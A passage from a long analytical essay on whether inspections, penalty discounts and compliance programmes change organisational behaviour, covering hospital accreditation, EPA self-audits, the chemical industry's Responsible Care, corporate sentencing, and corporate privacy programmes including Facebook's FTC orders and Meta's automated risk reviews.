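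In the United States, the Joint Commission inspects hospitals without notice every 18 to 36 months. According to AcademyHealth, the visit lasts a week, and losing accreditation may damage a hospital's reputation or even force it to close. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether patients fared differently during these visits.

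The study used admissions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared patients admitted to each hospital during the inspection week with those admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, which largely removes the effect of differences in quality between hospitals. Because the inspections were unannounced, patients were unlikely to have timed their admissions around them, and the number of admissions did not change significantly.

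Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. That is about one fewer death for every 550 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap in those hospitals was 0.38 percentage points, though the data were compatible with anything from 0.03 to 0.74.

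The researchers had thought an inspection might distract staff and harm patients. "It's an enormous fire drill for hospitals when the inspectors arrive," Jena said in *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (Medical Xpress, 2017). Barnett compared the result to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. But the study doesn't show what staff did differently. Preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which are closer to what inspectors look for, were no less common than usual. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports the team's view that general vigilance may explain the lower death rate. Hospitals may also have put more senior staff on the wards that week, which would save lives without anyone becoming more careful.

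The finding is mixed evidence on internalisation. Staff could evidently provide slightly better care than they normally did, with the same buildings and much the same patients, and the improvement did not last after the inspectors left. Yet the death rate differed by only about 2.5% of its usual level, so nearly all of the care that kept patients alive in inspection weeks was also there in ordinary weeks. Staff also may not be able to keep up the extra effort all year. People can work unusually hard for a week by postponing meetings, training and leave, but a hospital that did this permanently would soon have other problems.

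### From one behaviour to a whole culture

Each of these studies observed a small part of hospital life. Hand-washing is a demanding test because staff must do it so often, and a nurse who infects a patient by missing one wash will probably never find out. Someone who skips a few hand-washes on a busy shift may still count every surgical sponge and report every drug error, so low dispenser use is weak evidence that a ward is careless about safety in general.

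The figures may also describe some professions better than others. In the team's study of shifts, which used the same kind of badge, 65% of the caregivers were nurses and 4% were physicians, according to ISHN's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*. If the larger study had a similar mix, it could show little about doctors, whose example may well affect whether junior staff wash their hands.

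The two hospitals in Abu Dhabi show that compliance can stay high for years after an inspection, but not how often it does. The nine units that gave up tracking show only that staff can end up doing less than before, even after a long period of enforced practice. Barnett and colleagues' sample was large enough to describe American hospitals generally, but death rates don't measure what anyone believed or which habits changed.

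Researchers would get better evidence about a hospital's culture by measuring several unrelated behaviours in the same wards, including some that inspectors don't count. They could check whether the wards where staff keep washing their hands after the monitoring badges are removed are also the ones where nurses interrupt a careless consultant and managers postpone an operation because the team is short of staff. If the same wards did well on all of these, a shared attitude to safety would be a reasonable explanation. If different wards did well on each, hospitals would have to work on hand-washing, record-keeping and speaking up separately.

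## Pollution audits and ethics programmes adopted to reduce legal penalties

Several branches of US law reduce the penalty for a company that polices itself, and some lawmakers have since extended this approach to companies using AI. The prospect of lighter penalties gives even a company that cares nothing about clean air a reason to set up an audit programme. Regulators and courts then have to work out whether the programme has any effect.

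### What a polluter gains by reporting itself

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 for companies that discover they have broken federal environmental laws. Civil penalties under these laws generally have two parts. One takes back what the company gained by breaking the law, for instance by delaying the purchase of a filter. The other, called the gravity-based part, punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. EPA waives the whole gravity-based part for a company that meets nine conditions, but it can still collect the gain.

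The company must have found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system (a standing programme for preventing and detecting violations), not through monitoring the law already requires. It must tell EPA in writing within 21 days of when anyone working for it first has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred, and before a regulator would probably have found out anyway. In most cases it has 60 days from discovery to correct the violation. It must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. EPA gives no relief for violations that caused serious harm or breached an existing order, or for a repeat of the same violation at the same site within three years.

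A company that finds the problem by chance but meets the other eight conditions still gets 75% off the gravity-based part. Suppose a plant saved $50,000 by running without a filter, and the seriousness of the violation adds $150,000 to the penalty. If the plant found the problem in an audit and reported it, it would owe at most $50,000. If a worker noticed the problem by chance and the plant reported it, it could owe up to $87,500. If the plant waited for an inspector to find it, it could owe the full $200,000. The company therefore gets most of the discount for reporting and fixing the violation, and a smaller part for having a system to find violations.

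Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the agency may still collect what a company gained by delaying spending on pollution control, much as late taxpayers expect to pay interest, so that the company cannot undercut competitors that spent on time. The agency generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the policy's conditions, although individuals remain liable. It also does not routinely ask for companies' audit reports. If it did, managers might prefer not to look for violations.

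By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. By 2020, the total had reached nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey cited by EPA, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors discovered them.

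### When companies kept their promise to police themselves

Companies that use the Audit Policy also promise to keep policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) treated this promise as a symbolic commitment that might or might not mean anything. They looked for later improvement in how facilities managed compliance and how well they complied, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The sample included hundreds of facilities, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*.

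Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. It makes commercial sense that scrutiny of competitors would matter, because a plant manager who pays for leak checks while a rival plant goes uninspected will soon have to justify the expense to head office.

Facilities that made commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions were more likely to follow through than those that made them under one. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that watching companies works better than warning them. A manager who receives a letter threatening penalties may see the promise as a way to be left alone, and may consider the matter closed once the company has made it. But regulators probably also threaten companies they already distrust, so some of the difference may come from which companies receive threats.

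Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise. Short and Toffel argue that this substantially limits how well self-regulation can reform struggling organisations. Similarly, the hand-washing badges had a larger effect in hospital units with stronger norms.

Short and Toffel interpret their results as reflecting companies' own sense that they ought to obey the law, which they argue regulators can strengthen or undermine. But they did not establish that employees came to value self-policing. Facilities may have kept their promises best under heavy surveillance simply because they expected inspectors to notice if they didn't. The study is good evidence that a symbolic promise can change conduct, but it provides little evidence about whether the change would outlast the inspections. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace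 traditional enforcement.

### Whether a confession is a reliable signal

Regulators have too few inspectors to visit every plant often, so they would like to know which companies they can leave alone. A company that voluntarily discloses violations may be policing itself well, or it may just be trying to avoid attention. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Toffel and Short also found that regulators were already using self-reports as a rule of thumb for identifying companies that policed themselves well, and were moving enforcement resources away from those companies.

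In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short reported that facilities committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but they found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records. An inspector who treats all self-reported violations alike will therefore reduce scrutiny of some plants that have changed very little.

It is also hard to tell whether the promise to EPA caused the improvement. A new plant manager who takes pollution seriously may order an audit, report the results and repair the equipment in the same year. The plant would then get cleaner after its disclosure even if the promise had no effect. The disclosure would still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, but the improvement that followed would not show that offering reduced penalties makes careless companies more careful.

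Together, the two studies suggest that disclosure earns a company less scrutiny, but that scrutiny is one of the things that made companies keep their promises. This conflict has become more pressing since Pritzlaff (2025), then EPA's acting head of enforcement, told enforcement staff in *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* to make "compliance first" their guiding principle in civil cases. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* notes that the policy focuses on companies auditing and reporting themselves, and that some analysts worry it will lead to leniency. More self-reporting may do good if inspections continue at the old rate, but if they fall sharply, the Clean Air Act results give reason to expect more promises and less follow-through.

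### Responsible Care before outside audits

The American chemical industry tried self-policing on a larger scale after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and companies feared tighter regulation. Their trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The law gave members no fixed reduction in penalties, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a member facing a claim for environmental damage could use its participation to argue that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent.

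Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on matters such as emergency planning, process safety and pollution prevention. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not how much they had to achieve. Members had to reduce waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and a company could technically comply by using less office paper. Every year members assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

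King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to EPA each year. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business.

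Companies that polluted more than was typical for their industry were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between individual firms and facilities. That second analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began, so it can't settle whether membership did harm. Neither analysis gave any sign that membership helped.

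The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

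The results for accidents are different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Their method was designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% using the same starting rate. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

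The two sets of results are compatible if companies followed the codes that served their own interests. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, so managers have reason to use good advice on process safety even if nobody checks. They have less reason to cut routine emissions, because that mostly benefits the neighbours.

Responsible Care also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry more than it would have before, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed. Every member could benefit, including those that had changed nothing at their own plants.

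King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. According to research they cite, the institute was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It oversaw fewer companies than the chemical association did, and it could turn to a federal regulator with the power to close a plant. It twice gave that regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had never expelled a member for failing to follow its codes.

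### What changed when certification became compulsory

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Members were therefore promising mostly what the law already required. Quality Digest reports that performance had levelled off in some areas and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. After an intense dispute among its members, the association decided to require it.

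From 2005, accredited outside firms audited each member's headquarters and facilities. Members had to complete the audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* now cites these audits as evidence that members carry out the programme's requirements.

The reform is a useful test because it added the independent check that critics had said was missing, and left non-members as a comparison group. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared changes in emissions at member plants and other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison across 1,136 facilities and found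 no significant effect on accidents.

A likely reason is that the auditors, as with ISO 9001, certified that a company had a management system for setting goals and reviewing progress, and did not require any particular level of emissions. A plant could keep excellent records of its targets and still set modest ones. Such a plant would fit Bromley and Powell's concept of means-ends decoupling well.

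Finding no average effect doesn't rule out a small benefit, a larger one at some plants, or benefits from certification elsewhere. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. Both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Companies generally choose ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on all its members, including those that had argued against it. But companies that choose certification may already be inclined to cut pollution.

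### How the sentencing guidelines reward a compliance programme

American criminal law allows lower fines for companies with compliance programmes, whatever offence the programmes are meant to prevent. The US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organisations, in force since 1991, give judges a formula for fining a convicted company. The judge starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount set for that level of offence, then multiplies it by a factor based on the company's culpability score.

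The score starts at five and rises if, for instance, senior people took part in the offence or the company obstructed the investigation. An effective compliance and ethics programme lowers it by three points. Promptly reporting the offence, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility together lower it by five.

For a company at five points with a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the guidelines recommend a fine of between $10 million and $20 million. An effective programme would reduce the range to between $4 million and $8 million. If the company had no programme but reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility, the range would be $500,000 to $2 million. As under the Audit Policy, coming forward reduces the penalty more than having a programme does, even though the programme might have led the company to come forward.

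To have an effective programme under the guidelines, a company needs written standards, training, oversight by senior people, monitoring and a way for employees to report misconduct without fear of retaliation. It must also discipline offenders and correct weaknesses after an offence. Since 2004, companies have also been expected to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct. This brings the law close to requiring internalisation, although a judge can check whether training took place far more easily than whether anyone believed what it taught.

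Courts have hardly ever granted the sentencing reduction for compliance programmes. In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the Sentencing Commission reported that only 11 organisations had received it since 1992, and that about nine in ten convicted organisations had no programme. Judges see a programme only after it has failed to prevent a crime, which makes it hard to argue that the programme works. Prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge a company, so companies with convincing ones may never reach sentencing. The small number of reductions therefore doesn't show that the prospect of one had little influence on the programmes companies set up.

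### Outside pressure, executives and the place of ethics in the job

*Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) divides the features of ethics programmes in large American companies into those a company can easily keep separate from its ordinary work and those it has to build into that work. For example, a company can send every employee a code of ethics without changing anyone's job, but if it makes ethical conduct part of the annual appraisal, managers have to consider it whenever they decide on a promotion.

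Their survey and archival data generally supported the prediction that outside pressure encourages companies to adopt features they can keep separate from their everyday operations. Top managers' commitment was associated with both separate and integrated features. On this evidence, the prospect of a lower fine may be enough to produce an ethics office, but ethics will affect pay and promotion only if someone senior wants more than that. The checklist programmes in South Carolina's hospitals also went better where senior managers were engaged.

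The study compared companies at a single point in time, so it can't show where the executives' commitment came from. Some may have become committed because of outside pressure. A chief executive might begin to care about compliance after going through a criminal investigation, for example. Similarly, external motives for adopting ISO 9000 seem to have worked partly through internal ones. Pressure would then affect integration indirectly, which a simple comparison between pressure and commitment would miss.

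### Krawiec's charge and the Australian evidence

Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that legal discounts of this kind rest on the unproven assumption that compliance structures reduce misconduct. American law reduces liability for companies with "effective" structures in fields from environmental protection to employment discrimination and securities, but Krawiec found little evidence that the structures worked and some evidence that they didn't. A company could copy the outward features of a good programme, and a court would struggle to tell the difference. The law would then deter too little misconduct while companies spent heavily on programmes that achieved nothing. Krawiec had in mind cases like the insurer whose compliance programme hid deceptive selling.

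Krawiec's criticism applies less to the Audit Policy than to a rule that rewards companies merely for having a programme. To get a reduced penalty from the EPA, a company has to find and correct a violation, and Toffel and Short's results suggest that many companies then improved. Responsible Care in its first decade fits Krawiec's description more closely, at least on emissions.

Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large businesses in Australia about how they complied with competition and consumer protection law. Much of what they found supports Krawiec. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), they judged that most businesses had implemented their compliance systems only partially and half-heartedly. Businesses that had experienced enforcement by the regulator had more complete systems, which again suggests that penalty discounts work better alongside inspectors than in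 place of them.

In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), however, Parker and Nielsen found that formal systems made some difference to how businesses managed compliance in practice, as did managers' values and commitment and the resources available. This contradicts the claim that all compliance programmes are window dressing, although many could still be. Krawiec could fairly object that businesses described their own systems and conduct, and that managing compliance well isn't the same as breaking the law less often. A court that only counted the parts of a programme would give the same credit to a business whose managers used its complaints line to find problems as to one whose managers never read the complaints.

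## Corporate privacy programmes

Companies that handle personal data now employ privacy officers, review new products for privacy risks and record the reviews, largely because regulators expect it. Legal scholars have formed different impressions of this work in American companies. Bamberger and Mulligan (2011), in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed privacy executives and found them trying to do more than the law required. Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, interviewed the engineers who built the products and found that many could barely recall a privacy programme.

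At the time of this research, the United States had no general federal privacy law. Separate statutes covered areas such as medical records and banking, and relied mainly on "notice and choice", in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and lets them decide whether to accept. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, dealt with much of the rest through its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

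### What leading privacy officers described

In 1994, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found little sign of privacy work in seven American companies. According to Waldman's summary, some had no privacy policy and others ignored theirs. Smith blamed the law's vagueness and recommended stricter rules on the European model.

By the time of Bamberger and Mulligan's study, the statutes were hardly any clearer, but companies had hired chief privacy officers and made privacy audits routine. To find out why, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom others in the profession had identified as leaders. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, says there were nine, all at multinational corporations. The officers regarded the law as a minimum. They described themselves as stewards of customers' data and said their main aim was to keep customers' trust.

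Unlike Smith, Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that some vagueness in the law had helped. The FTC first acted against companies that broke their own privacy promises, then against other conduct that violated consumers' expectations. A company can hand a fixed list of rules to a lawyer, but if the regulator's view keeps developing, it needs somebody who follows the cases, guesses what the next one will be about and warns executives in time to change a product. Some of the privacy officers owed their jobs to an FTC action against their employer.

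State laws began to require companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and journalists and campaigners publicised the leaks, which added to the pressure on companies. Privacy officers also formed professional associations, where they could learn how others had handled the same problem. Because the companies' duties were vague, the officers could use their own judgement, and executives had reason to listen to them because of the FTC and the press.

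The officers recommended giving the head of privacy direct access to the chief executive and the board, and making managers in each business unit responsible for privacy in their own products. Some companies placed privacy specialists in the units, where they could notice problems while a product was still being designed. If these arrangements worked as described, privacy had become part of business decisions.

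The interviewees, though, were the leaders of their profession describing their own work. In South Carolina's hospitals, the people who led the checklist programme reported fuller use of the checklist than observers saw. The interviews are good evidence that some senior people valued privacy for its own sake, but weak evidence about what their companies built.

### What engineers remembered

Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, at companies ranging from Google and Facebook to start-ups. The article draws on a smaller group of 40 technologists and lawyers. Waldman found about a third of the interviewees through other interviewees, and others by approaching people at technology conferences.

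Many engineers took privacy to mean either telling users what happened to their data or keeping hackers out. Nine explicitly equated it with encryption. Encryption protects data from outsiders but doesn't limit what the company collects or does with it, so an engineer with this view could follow every security rule and still design an app that tracked its users all day.

Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case in a five-minute talk. If the group of 40 included all 14 lawyers Waldman interviewed, these eleven were about two in five of the technologists. Several engineers had never met a privacy specialist. One who had worked at a large sharing-economy company had never heard of any privacy checklist or assessment, and thought one would have helped.

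Companies that did hold privacy reviews often held them too late to affect the design. Former Google employees described having to get a finished product past the privacy team, much as they did with the legal and marketing departments. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." The team mostly asked whether anyone could hack the product, and some interviewees thought it was reluctant to hold up engineers' work. In-house lawyers often waited for engineers to come to them, but an engineer who doesn't recognise a privacy problem has no reason to ask.

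Privacy was also neglected when it conflicted with speed. A programmer who had worked at start-ups and larger companies had a thousand things to do, and privacy was only one of them. "It wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done," the programmer said. Tight schedules similarly overrode the overtime limits in the Guangdong toy factories.

Waldman also points to products whose design neglected privacy. Snapchat promised messages that disappeared, but recipients had several ways to keep them. The first version of the game *Pokémon Go* gave its maker full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in through Google, which the developers later called a mistake. These cases show that privacy reviews were missing or failed at some companies. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the public rarely hears about a product that a privacy officer fixed before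 launch.

Waldman acknowledged that the interviewees don't represent all engineers. Many had left the companies they described and may have forgotten training that made little impression. But if privacy had been an ordinary part of design work, more of them would probably have remembered it.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Waldman presented the interviews as a continuation of Bamberger and Mulligan's work, asking whether the officers' view of privacy had reached the rest of the company. If it hadn't, both accounts could be true. In an interview for *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, published by the IAPP, the main professional association for privacy staff, Waldman said that such programmes needed the support of the engineers who create the products.

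The samples account for much of the difference, since executives who design privacy programmes know more about them than programmers do. But Mulligan said in IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* that her later research with Bamberger in five countries included engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators as well as privacy officers.

Neither study compared an officer's account with those of engineers at the same company. The leading officers may have worked at unusually good companies whose engineers Waldman never met. They may also have described policies they had written but few engineers followed. Engineers may also have been unaware of some protections, such as a central team's automatic deletion of old records. Unseen protections can't explain the whole difference between the accounts, because the officers said they wanted privacy to be a design requirement, which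 designers would have noticed.

The main disagreement is over the effects of vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan saw it as giving committed privacy officers the freedom to go beyond the rules. Waldman argues that it lets companies choose an interpretation that suits them, usually before any court has ruled. Both can happen, and which is more likely probably depends on whether outsiders check on the company and whether its privacy officer has any power within it.

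The two sides are closer to agreement on the value of enforcement. Waldman found that companies which had faced strong intervention by regulators were better at making privacy part of design. This fits both Bamberger and Mulligan's account of the FTC and the finding that American factories kept their promises to police themselves more often when inspectors watched them closely. Google fits neither account easily, because a 2011 FTC settlement required it to run a privacy programme, and the people who described the box-ticking were former Google employees.

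As at the budget agency, the position of the staff may matter as much as their beliefs. If a sincere privacy officer has no part in designing the product, the privacy office has internalised a requirement that the engineering teams have not, much like the two engineering divisions that shared an ISO 9001 certificate.

### How companies' own procedures become proof of compliance

A privacy programme that has little effect on products may still affect the law, because courts and regulators can come to accept companies' own structures as proof that they comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea, called legal endogeneity, from research on employment discrimination. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues examined how grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became signs of compliance within organisations, and how judges then came to defer to them.

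Waldman sets out the sequence from Edelman's later book, *Working Law* (2016). The sequence begins with a law that states a goal without saying how to reach it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it. Personnel managers and lawyers had to decide what the ban meant in practice, and they tended to treat it as a legal risk. To reduce the risk of lawsuits, they wrote policies, ran training, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures. Professional networks spread these measures from company to company.

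Under these procedures, an employee who felt wronged first went to people the company paid, who applied rules the company had written. Some employees gave up at that point. When others went to court, lawyers on both sides argued about the procedures and gave less attention to whether discrimination had occurred. Judges at first mentioned the procedures, later treated them as relevant evidence, and in some cases accepted their mere existence as enough.

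The US Supreme Court had encouraged employers to rely on such procedures. In 1986 it held that simply having a grievance procedure does not protect an employer from a harassment claim, but suggested that a better procedure might. In 1998 it allowed a defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available. A judge who applies this test properly has to ask whether the procedure worked, and the problem Edelman described arises when judges do not ask.

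Under legal endogeneity, a company's compliance programme can lead a court to find that there was no violation. This goes further than reducing the penalty, which still leaves the violation on record.

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way, drawing on interviews with engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and firms that sell compliance software, and on conferences and product demonstrations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to protect privacy "by design and by default" but doesn't make clear what that involves. The FTC has required "adequate" notice without defining it. It is much easier to tell whether a company has met other duties, such as keeping records of how it uses data. Companies can concentrate on the duties that produce documents and interpret the rest as they like.

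Privacy staff also tend to redefine the risk as one to the company. The GDPR requires a company to assess the risk that its use of data poses to the people concerned, but several privacy lawyers and consultants told Waldman that companies often assess their own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity instead. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us."

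Suppose the company behind a fitness app wants to copy its users' address books. If it assessed the risk to people, it would consider the friends whose numbers are in them, who never agreed to this, and it might drop the feature. If it assessed the risk to itself, it might find that other apps do the same and that a fine is unlikely. Either way, it would have a completed form to show a regulator.

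Keeping records can still do some good. A company that has to list all the data it holds may find an old customer database that nobody needs and delete it. But Waldman found that software firms advertised their products mainly as a quick way to prepare for audits, which gives customers little reason to look for such problems.

The evidence that regulators defer to these structures, the last stage of the process, is weaker in privacy than in employment law. Waldman's examples include an FTC complaint that mentioned a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and cases in which a company's security was measured against the normal practice of its industry. Courts have long used normal practice as a starting point in negligence cases, where they also ask whether the practice is reasonable. The FTC later took action against TRUSTe for failing to recheck companies every year as it had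 promised. Waldman accepts that the process in privacy law is incomplete.

Legislators can also write companies' structures into the law directly. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman notes that Congress and American states with very different politics have converged on much the same model for new privacy laws, which combines rights for individuals with compliance duties for companies. Once people think of privacy law as assessments and privacy officers, a legislature is likely to require them. A company that already has them would then comply without changing anything.

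### Facebook under two federal orders

In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

Waldman explains that an assessment of this kind is less demanding than an audit. An auditor examines the evidence and reaches an independent conclusion, but these assessors could start from management's statements about the programme and test it against goals that management had set. In the first assessment of Google, under a similar order, the assessor concluded that the company's privacy controls were effective and cited Google's own description of them as the basis. Waldman could read only a redacted version, so the assessor may have done more checking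 than that version shows.

In 2018 Facebook admitted that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million users. The data came from a personality quiz app that collected information about the people who installed it and their friends. Facebook had learned of the misuse in December 2015. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm that assessed Facebook's privacy programme, still judged its controls effective for the two years to February 2017.

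Facebook had therefore met the requirement for regular assessments even though its privacy programme missed, or failed to act on, the kind of problem it was meant to prevent. Waldman argues that the company could repeatedly mislead the FTC because the assessments relied on statements from its own officers. The assessments may even have done harm by reassuring officials who might otherwise have investigated.

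In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accepted a stricter order. The order required it to assess the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, set up a privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify compliance. These terms addressed two of the weaknesses that Waldman's engineers had described, by requiring review before launch and making senior people answerable for it.

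According to Waldman, the new order still let the outside assessor rely entirely on documents that Facebook supplied. But when the FTC announced the settlement, it said that the assessor would gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. In 2023 the agency said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it proposed tighter restrictions, which the company contested. These findings give the FTC's account some support, but they also suggest that a $5 billion penalty had not been enough to make the programme work properly.

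### Meta's automated reviews

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since begun to automate these reviews. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* described internal documents setting out the change. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. The team itself must verify that it has done so before launch. *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025) reported that the system could handle up to 90% of updates to apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp.

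Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. Documents seen by NPR showed the company was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. IAPP's *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a broadcast with Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, presented the change as part of a wider overhaul that also brought more kinds of risk into the process.

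Replacing human reviewers with software doesn't necessarily make reviews worse. The reviews that Google's engineers remembered were done by people and achieved little. Software can apply the same questions to every small update, including those that an overworked reviewer would approve without scrutiny, and leave experts more time for difficult cases. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) disagree in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the campaign group EPIC, arguing that AI is unsuited to the task and that Meta's record gives no reason to trust it.

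The questionnaire is probably a bigger weakness than the AI. The system depends on the product team's answers, and the team then confirms its own compliance. A former Meta employee told NPR that engineers are not privacy experts. An engineer who thinks privacy means encryption, as many of Waldman's interviewees did, may answer honestly and still omit the main risk. The outside assessments under the first FTC order had a similar flaw, since they began with what the company said about itself.

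Meta also planned an exception for the European Union, where the law is stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. This suggests that Meta keeps human reviewers where the law gives it a reason to, since a company that valued human review for its own sake would presumably want it for American users too. But Meta may believe that automated reviews are good enough and that European regulators disagree. Better evidence would come from the launches that reviewers delayed or stopped before and after the change, and from what those delays cost.

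### European data protection officers and developers

European companies offer a comparison because they have worked under general privacy laws for much longer. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* criticised the debate over a new European law for concentrating on legal texts and largely ignoring what companies did. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compared the United States with Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where regulation left more for companies to decide, while companies in France and Spain concentrated more on compliance procedures.

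The same European directive applied in all four European countries at the time, so its wording can't explain why German companies did better than French ones. Since the 1970s, German law had required many companies to appoint a data protection officer. Strong practice can therefore develop around an office that companies had to create, at least where the officer has some freedom to define the job. But the comparison covers only leading companies in a few countries, and German customers or works councils may have demanded more of their companies regardless of the law.

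The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, made data protection officers compulsory for many organisations in the European Union. The officer reports to the highest level of management. The organisation must involve the officer in all matters concerning personal data and may not dismiss the officer for doing the job. These rules give officers the access to senior managers that Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees recommended. Fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue give those managers a reason to take the officer's advice seriously.

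Waldman doubts that this is enough, because a legally protected officer may still have no contact with the people designing products. A company can meet the duty to involve the officer by sending over a finished design for approval. Before it starts using data in a way that poses a high risk to people, it must also assess that use, but a team that has already spent six months on a feature will be tempted to use the assessment to justify it.

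In *Encoding Privacy* (2022), Grover interviewed 14 technical workers about their responsibility and ability to comply with the GDPR and California's privacy law. Grover treats compliance as dependent on developers' attitudes and experience, and uses the idea of legal endogeneity to explain why protection in practice falls short of the law. A company trying to close that gap needs to distinguish responsibility from ability. A developer who feels responsible but doesn't know how to delete a user's data from 12 connected systems needs time and better tools. If developers know how but think it is the lawyers' problem, they are unlikely to do it unless somebody checks.

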